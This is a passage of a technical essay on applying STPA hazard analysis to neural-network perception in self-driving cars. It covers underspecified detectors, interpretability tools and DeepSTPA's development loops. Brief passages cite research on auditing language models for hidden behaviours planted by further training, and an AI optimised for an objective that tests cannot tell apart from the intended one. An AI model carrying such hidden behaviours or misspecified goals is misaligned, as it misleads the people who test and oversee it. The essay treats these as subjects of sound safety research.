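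Most usefully for this purpose, they record that assumption in the control structure, as a property of the controller's process model. Another entry covers the environmental conditions, such as weather and temperature, that the designers considered. Because these entries are written before the scenarios, analysts can go through them during step four and ask what would happen if each were false or incomplete.

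These assumptions are stated, but the designers of a trained network may not know whether it finds the edge of the road by the kerb, the lane marking or the row of parked cars that usually stands there. The rule that every scenario needs a triggering condition also does not help analysts choose the right condition, because they could satisfy the rule by writing "snow" every time.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues present the bus stop as a simplified demonstration and do not claim that the approach scales to a whole city. They also say that STPA benefits from more guidance on building control structures for a particular field, because without it the quality of the analysis depends fundamentally on expert knowledge.

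### Systematic search or random brainstorming?

Zhu and colleagues criticized STPA more harshly in 2022. They had considered it as an alternative to their own method for finding triggering conditions, a two-dimensional matrix of prompts. According to Graubohm and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues objected that STPA gives too little guidance for drawing the control structure and too little structure for deriving scenarios and causes, so analysts fall back on random brainstorming.

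Graubohm and colleagues accept that both gaps exist but say that they only make STPA harder to apply. In their experience, the search for causes is systematic. Analysts start from a specific unsafe control action, consider each source of information in turn, and look for anything that could cause that hazard. They argue that the result is therefore not limited to the experience and ideas of individuals, and that STPA can be used to check and extend a list that experts have already brainstormed.

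The reply is convincing about how STPA traces a hazard to a component. The 103 scenarios came from combining 12 UCAs with a fixed set of causes, so another team with the same diagram would probably produce a similar list. The reply is less convincing about the last step, from "the perception system supplies wrong information" to "the sun is low". As in the dusk example, that step depends on what the analyst already knows or can find in a catalogue such as the one in ISO 21448. Zhu and colleagues' criticism therefore still applies to this step, where analysts of learned perception most need help.

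Ejaz and Chikonde (2022), in *STPA for Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Traffic Systems*, took the brainstorming for granted. They analysed a driverless car turning left across oncoming traffic at a junction without signals, and collected the causal factors in a brainstorming process. They then drew the factors and UCAs as a network of connected points and used its structure to rank them. One of their measures was betweenness, which in its usual form is

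$$b(v)=\sum_{s\neq v\neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}.$$

$\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between points $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. Inadequate planning of road maintenance by the road authority scored highest. This finding is useful because someone who considers only sensors would probably overlook the organisation responsible for the lane markings.

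However, the betweenness score measures how central a factor is in a diagram that came from the brainstorming, so a factor that nobody mentioned cannot receive a score. The score also does not measure how often a factor causes harm. To address this, Ejaz and Chikonde recommend adding a probabilistic link between causal factors and unsafe control actions.

### The claim of completeness

Haixia, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *Complete Safety Analysis of Known and Unknown Scenarios in Autonomous Vehicles* that an ideal control structure should include all causes of failure, so that the analysis covers every root cause that could violate a safety goal. They acknowledge that working out what "all" implies is a central challenge. They respond by adding a model of the driving environment, which describes the car's relations to its user, surroundings and other traffic.

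Yang, Di and colleagues gave a fuller version of the argument in 2023, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*. The two papers share at least two authors. If analysts start from a list of driving scenarios, the list may be very long and may omit relevant ones. Yang and colleagues propose treating scenarios as results of the interaction between the car and its environment. They argue that completeness is then "no longer theoretically impossible".

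This is true in a limited sense. Suppose the model of the environment has $k$ variables, and variable $i$ can take $n_i$ values. The number of possible situations at any moment is

$$N=\prod_{i=1}^{k}n_i.$$

With six variables of five values each, $N$ is 15,625, and a program could go through every situation. The analysis would be complete for that model, but if clothing is not one of the six variables, none of the 15,625 situations includes it. Adding clothing with four values raises the total to 62,500, which a computer can still handle, but someone must first think of adding it. For a trained network, the relevant variables are the ones its output depends on, and nobody has a list of them.

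Yang and colleagues' own model is narrower than the argument needs. They start from a description of the ODD in six groups, including road infrastructure, objects and environmental conditions, but use only a few of its elements to keep the model simple. Their example is a highway pilot, a system that drives on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. They report 13 hazards and 24 control flows, considering only the controllers for the overall trip and for following a given path. This count excludes the controller that plans manoeuvres, though they call it the most critical. They stop at unsafe control actions and leave the detailed model and the scenario analysis to a later paper.

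By contrast, Ahlbrecht and colleagues say of their own method that nobody can guarantee a complete behaviour specification or a complete set of hazards for an automated vehicle in an open environment. Graubohm and colleagues leave open how anyone could check the thoroughness of an STPA. For learned perception, the sceptics have the stronger case. A complete list of combinations would still be very useful for finding interactions between conditions that engineers already know, such as a wet road and a low sun.

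### Other methods and other analysts

If STPA is incomplete, it matters whether it still does better than the alternatives. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) compared the four methods on an automatic emergency braking system, which is close to the case considered here. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause an accident.

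They evaluated the methods with the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a model of why people take up a new tool, and discuss each method's advantages and the possibility of combining them. This can help a safety manager choose a method that engineers will be willing to use, but that willingness doesn't reliably indicate how many real causes the method finds. The fertilizer-plant trial was better designed to measure this, because the STPA team's findings could be checked against a later incident whose causes the team did not know. A comparable trial for learned perception would give several teams the design of a vehicle whose network has a flaw that the organizers know about but don't disclose.

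In *AV-SLAF*, Lyu, Kou and colleagues combine STPA with cause trees and a model of the algorithm's internal workings, and consider performance limitations and triggering conditions in different layers of the ODD. Qi and colleagues also examine the inside of the learned component in DeepSTPA.

A language model could replace some of the human analysts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which proposes a self-validating form of hazard analysis using language models, cites a 2023 case study of STPA with ChatGPT. Models have improved so much since then that the study's results are mainly of historical interest.

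In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) present free software that uses language models for parts of the analysis. They tested it on STPA models that engineers and researchers had made for real systems, and report high accuracy and savings in time and effort. If accuracy was scored against the human analyses, however, it measures agreement with the analysts. A language model that named reflective clothing where the analysts had not would not score higher for it, and might score lower.

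Language models could be especially helpful with the step that Graubohm and colleagues found too vague, because their training data covers conditions such as low sun, wet leaves and roadside work, and they can propose hundreds of them in minutes. But they can learn no more about the perception network's weights from a control structure diagram than a human can, so engineers would have a much longer list of assumptions to confirm.

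### Scenarios and the errors of real networks

None of these studies reports comparing its loss scenarios with the errors of a real network. Graubohm and colleagues worked at the concept stage, before there was a finished network to test, and Ahlbrecht and colleagues analysed a concept vehicle. Yang and colleagues worked on the design of a real car but stopped before developing loss scenarios. Acar Celik and colleagues' method leads to metrics that engineers would still have to apply.

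Zimmermann was in the best position to make the comparison, since openpilot is public and in use. She discusses a black-box assessment, which studies a system from the outside, and gives an example that groups driving situations by weather and relative speed. But she presents the assessment as a possible extension of STPA and leaves its evaluation to future work.

The comparison would need two figures. Engineers would run the network on labelled recordings, investigate a sample of its misses and calculate

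$$c=\frac{\text{misses with a cause named in a scenario}}{\text{all misses investigated}},\qquad y=\frac{\text{named conditions that raise the miss rate}}{\text{all named conditions tested}}.$$

Suppose they investigate 200 misses, and 120 have causes on a list of 18 conditions. Then $c$ is 60%, and the other 80 misses could reveal assumptions that the analysts did not name. If 12 of the 18 conditions raise the miss rate, $y$ is 67%. Both figures are necessary because an analyst can raise $c$ by listing every condition imaginable, which will usually lower $y$. Establishing the cause of each miss is the difficult part, and it may take controlled tests like those AAA carried out with clothing.

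The closest available evidence is the drop in detection that Mahin and colleagues measured in rain, one of Graubohm and colleagues' 18 conditions. This makes rain sensible to include for camera networks in general, but it does not confirm the scenario for the car Graubohm and colleagues analysed. Rain is also the condition an engineer would least need STPA to identify.

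## Whether the causal reasoning holds when the network cannot be read

The analysts in the dusk example could not say which features of the image led the network to leave the person out. Engineers can print every weight in such a network, but nobody can tell from them whether the output depends on contrast, clothing or something else. STPA explains an unsafe action by the controller's model of the situation, and analysts cannot inspect that model in a trained network.

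### What a process model is

In the terms of Thomas (2024), a controller forms its process model from feedback and other information, and its control algorithm chooses an action to suit. If $y_t$ is the latest feedback, $m_t$ the process model and $a_t$ the action, the controller works like this:

$$m_t=U(m_{t-1},\,y_t),\qquad a_t=K(m_t)$$

$U$ is the rule that updates the process model, and $K$ is the control algorithm.

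In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, Thomas (2020) follows Leveson: a process model contains the present state, the ways that state can change, and the relations that must hold among the variables. For the planner at dusk, the state might be that a person is in the lane 30 m ahead. A possible change is that people step aside when a car approaches, and a required relation is that the stopping distance stays below the distance to the person. The rule about stepping aside is an environmental assumption, and it remains in the model even when the road is empty.

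In conventional software, each variable in the controller's process model has a name. Thomas (2013) has analysts draw up a table with one column for the control action, one for each process-model variable, and one for whether the combination is hazardous. For the brake command, the variables could be whether a person is in the lane, whether another vehicle is close behind and whether the road is wet. If each variable has two values, the table has eight rows. A programmer can point to the line of code that sets each variable.

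Thomas (2018) labels the same control loop as applying to both humans and computers. A person's process model has no variable names, so analysts infer it from the person's training, the available displays and the person's actions.

A trained network's nearest equivalent to a process model has two parts. The weights stay fixed while the car drives and encode whatever the network learned in training about how people, roads and light usually appear together. The activations, the numbers the network's units output for one image, change from frame to frame and correspond more closely to the present state. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, define an AI controller's process model as its understanding of the controlled process, acquired through the various stages of training. Their definition identifies where the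 model came from but gives no way to list its contents.

| Controller | Where the process model is | How analysts learn what it contains | How engineers correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | Named variables and rules in the code | They read the code and log the values | They edit the code |
| Person | The person's mind | They infer it from training, displays and actions, or ask | They change the training or the displays |
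| Trained network | Weights and activations, with no names | They infer it from outputs, or change an input or activation and observe the effect | They retrain with other data, or sometimes switch off a part |

The network also lacks a boundary between $U$ and $K$. Take any reversible re-coding $T$ of the process model, and suppose that a second controller stores $m'_t=T(m_t)$ instead of $m_t$. It decodes the stored model before each update and each decision, and encodes the updated model again:

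$$m'_t=T\big(U(T^{-1}(m'_{t-1}),\,y_t)\big),\qquad a_t=K\big(T^{-1}(m'_t)\big)$$

This controller behaves exactly like the original, although its "beliefs" look different. In software, we can tell which version is the real one from the programmer's variable names, but for a network we cannot tell from behaviour alone. This helps explain why Graubohm and colleagues found that flaws in the process model and in the control algorithm had the same possible causes.

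### Three uses of one variable

Mars Polar Lander's stored touchdown value was useful to analysts in three ways. It led them to ask what could make the software record a touchdown in the air. It helped them explain the loss, because the software would have shut down the engines while the value was still set. It also let engineers write a requirement for when the software must clear the value, and check that it did. When the code is readable, these uses are easy to confuse, because inspecting the one variable is enough for all three.

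In the dusk example, the corresponding entry is "the process model contains an empty lane". It is about as useful a prompt as the lander's variable was. Analysts can ask what would make a detector report an empty lane when someone is there, which is how they arrived at the dark coat. The entry is much weaker as an explanation, because it restates the missed detection without identifying what in the image produced it. The matching requirement, "the process model must contain the person", does not correspond to any line of code that an engineer could edit.

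### The argument that STPA can cope

The best argument that it matters little whether the network can be read is that analysts have long applied STPA to human operators, whose reasoning they cannot read either. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended the method to help analysts understand why an operator's unsafe action may have seemed appropriate at the time. They applied it to stall recovery, with scenarios from Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the crew had held the nose too high until the wings stalled. The stall warning then stopped because the measured speed was too low for the computer to treat as valid. When a pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose, the warning sounded again. Lowering the nose was correct, but in the cockpit it could look like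 the cause of the stall.

Nobody on board survived, so no one could ask the pilots what they believed. The explanation is still useful because it identifies feedback that could mislead many pilots, and engineers can improve the warning without knowing what a particular pilot thought.

*A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) applied the extension to the safety pilot of a research aircraft at the German Aerospace Center. The analysis lists the variables in the pilot's mental model, then the possible flaws in them for individual unsafe control actions. It led to recommendations on design, operation and operator training. The analyst supplied the names of the variables, and an analyst could do the same for a perception network.

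Engineers can also often make a system safer without knowing what the controller believed. Thomas gives the example of a monostable gear shifter, which springs back to the same position after each use. The US road-safety regulator found that it gave drivers poor tactile and visual feedback and made them more likely to select the wrong gear. Audi used a similar design in its A8, but the car's software applies the parking brake if the driver gets out. This protects people whatever gear the driver thought the car was in. The lidar check mentioned earlier could protect the person in the dark coat in the same way.

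Thomas's newer procedure first divides scenarios by input and output, and this step does not need the process model either. A recorded image and object list are usually enough.

In one respect, a network is even easier to study than a pilot. Engineers can test a copy of it on the same image a million times, changing one detail each time, whereas a pilot would get tired and remember earlier trials.

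### Where a network differs from a pilot

These are good reasons to keep the process model as a prompt. But the comparison with a human operator tends to hide how much analysts draw on their own minds to guess what the operator believes. An analyst who imagines sitting in a cockpit has similar eyes to the pilot's and much the same concepts, so "The pilot thought the aircraft was flying too fast" is one of a few ordinary beliefs to consider. With a network, the right candidate may not be ordinary at all. MonoDepth treated a fridge on the road as part of the road surface, and no analyst would have predicted this by imagining how a driver sees a fridge.

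People can also answer questions. Investigators could not question the crew of flight 447, but they can put other pilots in a simulator with the same displays and ask them why they acted as they did. The pilots' answers are not fully reliable, but they usually give investigators something to check.

Some driving networks now also answer questions about a scene or describe it in words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) point out that such methods expose additional outputs, whereas their own study looks for the internal features that the planner uses. A network could output "slowing for the pedestrian" even if its braking depended on the car in front.

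Decades of research on fatigue, distraction and confusing displays have also given analysts a list that probably covers most of the errors a human operator will make. The lists for neural networks are much newer and contain general weaknesses such as brittleness, so analysts cannot use them to identify a particular coat or street that a network might misread.

### Two detectors with the same test results

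In a hypothetical pair of pedestrian detectors, the output of detector B depends on the outline of a body, and that of detector S on the small dark shadow where the feet meet the ground. Dependence on the shadow is plausible, since MonoDepth needed a strong edge in the same place. The crews recorded the training and test images in sunshine and under street lamps, so wherever a person's outline is visible, the shadow is too. Of 10,000 people in the test images, both detectors find the same 9,900 and miss the same 100, who are almost entirely hidden behind parked cars.

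Now the person in the dark coat stands in the lane at dusk, before the lamps come on. The coat is almost as dark as the shopfront behind it, so B has no outline to detect. The light comes evenly from the whole sky, so there is hardly any shadow, and S misses the person as well. The analysts write this loss scenario:

A person in a dark coat is in the lane at dusk. The camera and the computer are working, but the training images show few people in this light. The object list omits the person, so the planner's process model represents the lane as empty.

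Every sentence is true of both detectors, but the causes and remedies differ. A pale coat would probably have saved the person if the car had used B, but would have made no difference with S. A car using S would also miss someone in a pale coat at noon under a heavy overcast sky.

To find out which detector they have, engineers must separate the outline from the shadow:

| Outline | Shadow at the feet | Detector B | Detector S |
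|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Present | Finds the person | Finds the person |
| Clear | Removed | Finds the person | Misses the person |
| Hidden | Present | Misses the person | Finds the person |
| Hidden | Removed | Misses the person | Misses the person |

The test images and the dusk scene include only people with both cues or neither, and the detectors agree in those cases. Rereading the scenario or collecting more images of the same kind will therefore not distinguish the detectors. Engineers have to create the other two combinations by intervention. They could edit the shadow out of an image, or put a dummy under a large sheet that diffuses the light.

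Machine-learning researchers call this situation underspecification: the data and the tests do not determine which of several equally good networks training will produce. If the weights of the two detectors give the same average penalty,

$$\hat R(\theta_B)=\hat R(\theta_S),$$

then the penalty gives no reason to prefer either. The outcome depends on things like the network's design, its random starting weights and the order of the examples. A team that retrains the same code on the same data may therefore get a different dependency with an identical score, so engineers would have to repeat any intervention on the new version.

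The test score is also weaker evidence of agreement between the two detectors than it seems. Let $d$ be the share of people on whose images the detectors disagree. The chance of seeing no disagreement among $n$ people is $(1-d)^n$, so perfect agreement on $n=10{,}000$ people shows with 95% confidence that $d$ is below about 0.03% for images from the same source. This bound does not apply to images taken in other conditions, such as on a dull day, when $d$ could be close to 100%.

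Barrett and colleagues describe a very similar loss scenario, although theirs concerns an AI system's objectives. A human controller believes that developers have optimised an AI for X, but training has optimised it for something slightly different, X′, and the tests do not distinguish the two. They treat the human's belief as the false process model. For the detectors, the false process model would be the engineers' belief that their network detects outlines, which analysts can learn by asking them. Analysts can therefore write a precise scenario about a false belief without examining the network's internals, but they still need the intervention to learn that the belief is false.

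*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes two real networks that differ in a similar way. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and converts each one into a list of numbers called a token. The researchers removed one token at a time to see which mattered to the output. The important tokens lay inside the box around the object in one network but outside it in the other, which suggests that the second network relies on a spurious correlation. The method would probably catch a detector that depends on pedestrian crossings, but it might not catch detector S, because a box drawn around a person usually includes the ground at their feet.

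### Dependencies that appear only in combination

Real detectors probably mix cues, which makes the intervention harder to design. Suppose a detector computes

$$s=0.6\,b+0.4\,c$$

where $b$ measures how clear the outline is and $c$ how clear the shadow is, both from 0 to 1, and it reports a person when $s$ exceeds 0.5. In good light, an engineer edits out the shadow. The score drops from 1.0 to 0.6, the detector still reports the person, and the engineer concludes that shadows don't matter. A colleague leaves the shadow in place and halves the clarity of the outline. The score is now 0.7, so outlines do not seem to matter much either. At dusk both things happen together, the score is 0.3, and the detector misses the person.

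Changing one condition at a time would not have revealed this dependency, although each experiment was sound. A loss scenario is useful because it describes a whole situation. If an analyst has written down the dark coat, the even light and the unlit lamps, engineers can test that combination even if the scenario's explanation is wrong.

### Turning the cause into a requirement

*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists unintended behaviour beyond what the requirements specify as one of the ways software can be unsafe. Detector S's dependence on shadows is an example, and a reviewer who compared the code with the requirements would not find it.

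With conventional software, engineers can fix the flaw by adding a requirement about the process model, such as when to clear a stored value. They cannot write "the detector must not use shadows" in the same way, because there is no variable to inspect. They can instead write a requirement about inputs and outputs, such as that removing a person's shadow, with everything else unchanged, must not make the detector miss more than 1% of the people it found before. If they test 300 suitable pairs of images and the detector misses nobody in the edited versions, they can be 95% confident that it meets this limit for images of that kind, since $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$.

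The requirement still holds in this form, but it depends on someone having named shadows. It also covers only the conditions in the 300 pairs, so the detector that uses mixed cues could pass in good light and fail at dusk.

### What researchers have found inside driving networks

Since 2025, researchers have made progress in examining driving networks directly. Two studies from 2026 used sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that express a driving network's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one thing a person can recognise.

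Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied this to GTRS and iPad, two networks that score possible paths for the car and choose the best. They examined the layer just before the scoring. In GTRS, one group of features was active when another car was ahead. These features influenced the predicted collision risk, as expected, but also the score for obeying traffic lights, apparently because a close car in front often means that the autonomous vehicle is nearing a junction.

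This is the kind of environmental assumption an analyst would want to find. It resembles the earlier example of a network that brakes mainly when the car in front does. A natural test would be to have the car approach a red light with no vehicle ahead. The study did not report that test, so it establishes the influence on the score but not whether that influence is dangerous.

Motzkus and Bernhard also found that removing iPad's rear camera changed none of the features and that the camera had no measurable influence on the output. An analyst drawing the control structure would almost certainly include an arrow from a rear camera to the driving system and conclude that the system has feedback about traffic behind. The earlier UCA about braking hard with another vehicle close behind depends on that feedback, but in this network the arrow would represent a camera that has no measurable effect.

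Gagvani and colleagues studied a simpler planner that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route. They edited images to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or pedestrians, and left the other inputs unchanged. In one example, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to a complete stop. They also artificially strengthened individual features and measured the effect on braking.

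If a feature represents a reason to stop, a stop-related edit should activate it more strongly, and strengthening it directly should make the car brake harder. The directions of the two effects matched in 61% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. Their correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking. These features are related to the planner's behaviour, but knowing which ones respond to a pedestrian does little to predict which ones make the car brake.

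The pedestrian experiment could also miss a flawed environmental assumption. To keep the edited scenes plausible, the researchers' software fitted each edit to its scene, for example by adding pedestrians only where a crossing was visible. Such edits would not reveal whether the planner depended on crossings to respond to pedestrians. An analyst's loss scenario could help because it may call for a less typical scene, such as a tow-truck operator in the middle of a block.

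Images alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and images combined with the route or the car's recent motion accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the route and the motion without the image. These shares depend on which routes and motions the researchers combined, but they suggest that some assumptions may lie outside the camera input. For instance, a planner could depend on the next few seconds resembling the last few.

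Neither study examined a stand-alone pedestrian detector. Gagvani and colleagues took image features from an unmodified pretrained vision network and analysed only the planning part. Their tests were open-loop, meaning the planned path never affected what the camera recorded next.

Tools for interpreting a network can also rely on shortcuts. One common tool is the concept probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from a network's activations whether something is in the image. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that such probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A probe for people might detect pavements instead, and an engineer who found it active at dusk would wrongly conclude that the network had detected the person.

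*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For the dusk scenario, engineers could run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the detector. If the copy also seems to have a "low-contrast person" feature, finding one in the trained detector is very weak evidence of what it has learned.

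### Dependencies nobody has a word for

Detector S's dependency is easy to describe once someone has thought of it, but other dependencies may not be. A network could depend on a texture at one scale, or on a mixture of colour and sharpness that happened to separate people from walls in the training data. Loss scenarios and analysts' questions to experts are both expressed in words, so a dependency that nobody can describe will not enter the analysis, however thorough the team is.

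Motzkus and Bernhard say that a complete dictionary of clear meanings for every feature is "generally not feasible". They also warn that heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a feature, have trouble displaying hue, lighting or weather. A heatmap can highlight a shadow at someone's feet, but dusk has no location in the image. This limitation matters here because the network's most likely environmental assumptions include ones about conditions that affect the whole image.

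Their study also shows that engineers can act on a feature without naming it. The researchers selected one feature because it had a harmful influence on several scores, and two more because they were closely correlated with it. Switching off all three raised the network's overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The original network, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524. The car also drove more cautiously. Its compliance with the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while its progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

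That is a repair, but analysts cannot ask a road engineer how often feature 177 will mislead the car, or add the feature to the ODD as a condition to avoid. Someone would first have to collect the scenes in which it is active and find out what they have in common.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) presents a method that searches for dependencies without anyone having to name them first. For a given class, it finds an internal concept that strongly influences the output, then checks how often other concepts are active in the same images. It flags a concept the network relies on as spurious if that concept rarely accompanies the class in unbiased data, and counts it as causal if it often does. Unlike most earlier methods, it doesn't require a human to inspect the images to find candidates.

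This method could find a dependence on crossings if the dataset included many people away from them. It would probably not flag detector S, because nearly everyone in ordinary images has a shadow at their feet. By the definitions in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, the shadow would count as causal. The method relies on a dataset instead of the analyst's imagination, but someone still has to decide what the dataset should include.

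### Single-purpose neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too muddled to study. Anthropic (2023), for example, cited a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several results from 2026 suggest that this view of neurons was too pessimistic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that language model neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features.

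Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

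Some of this probably carries over to perception. Cammarata also studied image classifiers and found that ordinary improvements to the design of InceptionV1, with no increase in network size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Many perception networks start from general image models, so their neurons may be fairly readable too. But classifying a photograph is a different task from locating a small, dark figure at dusk, and the 90% and 1% figures come from language models.

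If detectors do have such neurons, the problem of detectors B and S becomes much easier. Engineers could look for a neuron that responds to shadows at people's feet, switch it off and see whether detections disappear. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in language models that had received additional training. Their approach included comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. A carmaker that trains a general vision model further on its own recordings could try the same comparison to see what the driving data changed.

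A neuron that responds to only one concept may still be too general to reveal an assumption. Cammarata found that when a network has less capacity, its neurons cover coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. A network small enough to run quickly in a vehicle might have one neuron for people in general, and the neuron's label would not show that it responds poorly to people in dark coats.

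A network may also use too many neurons to explain in a loss scenario. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed for each token, roughly a word, rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 within the Gemma 3 family. If large perception networks behave similarly, a full account of why the network missed one person could be far too long for a loss scenario, even if every neuron in it had a clear meaning.

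A missed person is also hard to explain because analysts must work out why something did not happen. Researchers usually interpret a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly, but the person in the dark coat may not activate any relevant neuron strongly. Motzkus and Bernhard describe a related difficulty with scores such as traffic-light compliance. Their methods work best on strong signals, but these scores are high when there is no evidence of a violation. Engineers could compare the missed image with an edited copy in which the detector does find the person, and look for neurons whose activations differ. To make that copy, they first have to decide whether to brighten the coat or add a shadow.

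## Extending the analysis to training and to network layers

Nobody can read a perception network's assumptions from its weights, but analysts can ask people why they made the decisions that shaped those weights, such as where to record, which images to keep, how to label them and when to stop training. A standard control structure leaves these people out because it describes the car while it is driving.

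Qi and colleagues, whose emergency braking system was discussed earlier, proposed an extension of STPA called DeepSTPA. They first surveyed 31 papers on STPA for systems with learned components, comparing what each paper modelled and how it modified the method. The papers generally left out the development of the component, and they treated the component as the smallest unit of analysis. DeepSTPA therefore adds control loops for development and unsafe control actions (UCAs) for individual layers of the network.

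### Development as a set of control loops

The added loops cover data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. For a pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

| Loop | Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Data team | Choose what to record, keep and label | Number of images in each condition, labelling errors |
| Training | Training engineers | Set the loss function and other settings, stop training | Average penalty after each pass through the data |
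| Evaluation | Test engineers | Accept or reject a network | Share of people found in the test images |
| Deployment | Release managers | Release, restrict or withdraw a network | Reports from cars on the road |

Analysts then apply the usual four types of UCA to each action. In Qi and colleagues' braking system, the network learns by trial and error, and a reward function adds points for good outcomes and subtracts them for bad ones. One of their UCAs is that the developers provide an incomplete reward function.

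Suppose the reward function subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle and one point for each second of unnecessary braking, but has no term for pedestrians. Braking for a pedestrian for three seconds then loses three points, while driving on loses none, so training will favour driving on. The function contains the assumption that *only vehicles ever block the lane*, and anyone who reads the function can see this.

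Another of their UCAs is that the developers set the wrong hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training. One hyperparameter, the discount factor $\gamma$, can contain an assumption about traffic. It determines how much later rewards count, so a penalty $t$ steps in the future has the weight $\gamma^t$. At ten steps per second, a collision three seconds away has a weight of $0.99^{30}\approx0.74$ if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only $0.9^{30}\approx0.04$ if $\gamma$ is 0.9. The lower value makes sense only if the car never needs to start braking that early. Many other hyperparameter mistakes, such as a bad learning rate, may produce a poor network but have nothing to do with the environment.

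Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, had already extended STPA to a similar arrangement, in which software changes a controller while the system is running. They divide such a system into a managed part, which does the work, and a managing part, which adapts the managed part. They criticise existing hazard analyses for looking for causes only in the managed part. An STPA that covers the driving network but not its training likewise misses causes that arise in training.

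They also classify adaptations by how engineers can show them to be safe. In one class, the managing part chooses from a fixed set of options, each safe only under certain conditions, and must check those conditions before it switches. A car that changes from a daytime network to a night-time network would belong to this class, and its engineers would have to write down what counts as night, which is an environmental assumption. Diemert and Weber applied their method to three systems from the literature, which shows that it is workable for adaptation during operation, but it fits monthly retraining by a development team less closely.

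### A data team that omits a condition

Qi and colleagues' braking network learns from rewards, whereas most perception networks learn from labelled images. For those, the most important decisions about the environment belong to the data team. In the tow-truck case, the team is the controller, its action is to request recordings, and the process it controls is the dataset. The feedback is a coverage report that counts the images in each condition. The UCA might read:

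*The data team does not request night recordings of people in reflective workwear when the car will drive past roadworks at night.* [H-1]

Thomas's four classes of scenario work here too. The details in the table are invented.

| Class | Loss scenario | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The team knows about the roadworks but believes that reflective clothing makes everyone easier to detect, so it requests nothing extra. | Reflective clothing never makes a person harder to detect. |
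| Unsafe feedback | The coverage report counts images by time of day, weather and road type. Every count is above its target. The report has no count for clothing. | People on the road differ only in the ways that the report counts. |
| Unsafe control path | The team requests the recordings, but an automatic filter deletes overexposed images, including most of those in which headlights hit the strips. | An overexposed image never shows a person who matters. |
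| Unsafe process behaviour | The recordings reach the dataset but make up 400 of its 400,000 images of people, so training hardly responds to them. | People in such clothing are rare enough to count for little. |

(In the last row, even if the average penalty on the 400 images is ten times that on the others, they contribute only about 1% of the total.)

Analysts can examine the data team's process model much more easily than the network's. They can ask team members what they believe about reflective clothing and why, read the filter's code, and look at the columns of the coverage report.

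The control structure also exposes a problem that analysts could miss if they interviewed only the data team. If the test engineers take their images from the same recordings as the data team, reflective clothing is missing from their feedback as well. Each team may then rely on the other to notice the gap, because the test engineers accept a network that finds 99% of the people in the test set, and the data team takes that figure as evidence of good coverage.

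But analysts who had not thought of reflective clothing could write only that the data team "does not request recordings of a relevant condition". They could then ask how the team decides what is relevant. If the team copied its list from the ODD, the analysts would know where to look for omissions, though not what they are. They could compare the list with police reports, or ask people who work on roads at night. This is easier than guessing what a network responds to, but there is still no clear point at which to stop.

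### What a layer can do wrong

DeepSTPA's other addition is to treat the layers of the network as parts with their own functions. Many image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, called a kernel, moves across the image. The stride is the number of pixels it moves at each step. Qi and colleagues include UCAs for a kernel or stride that is too large, which can make a layer lose fine detail.

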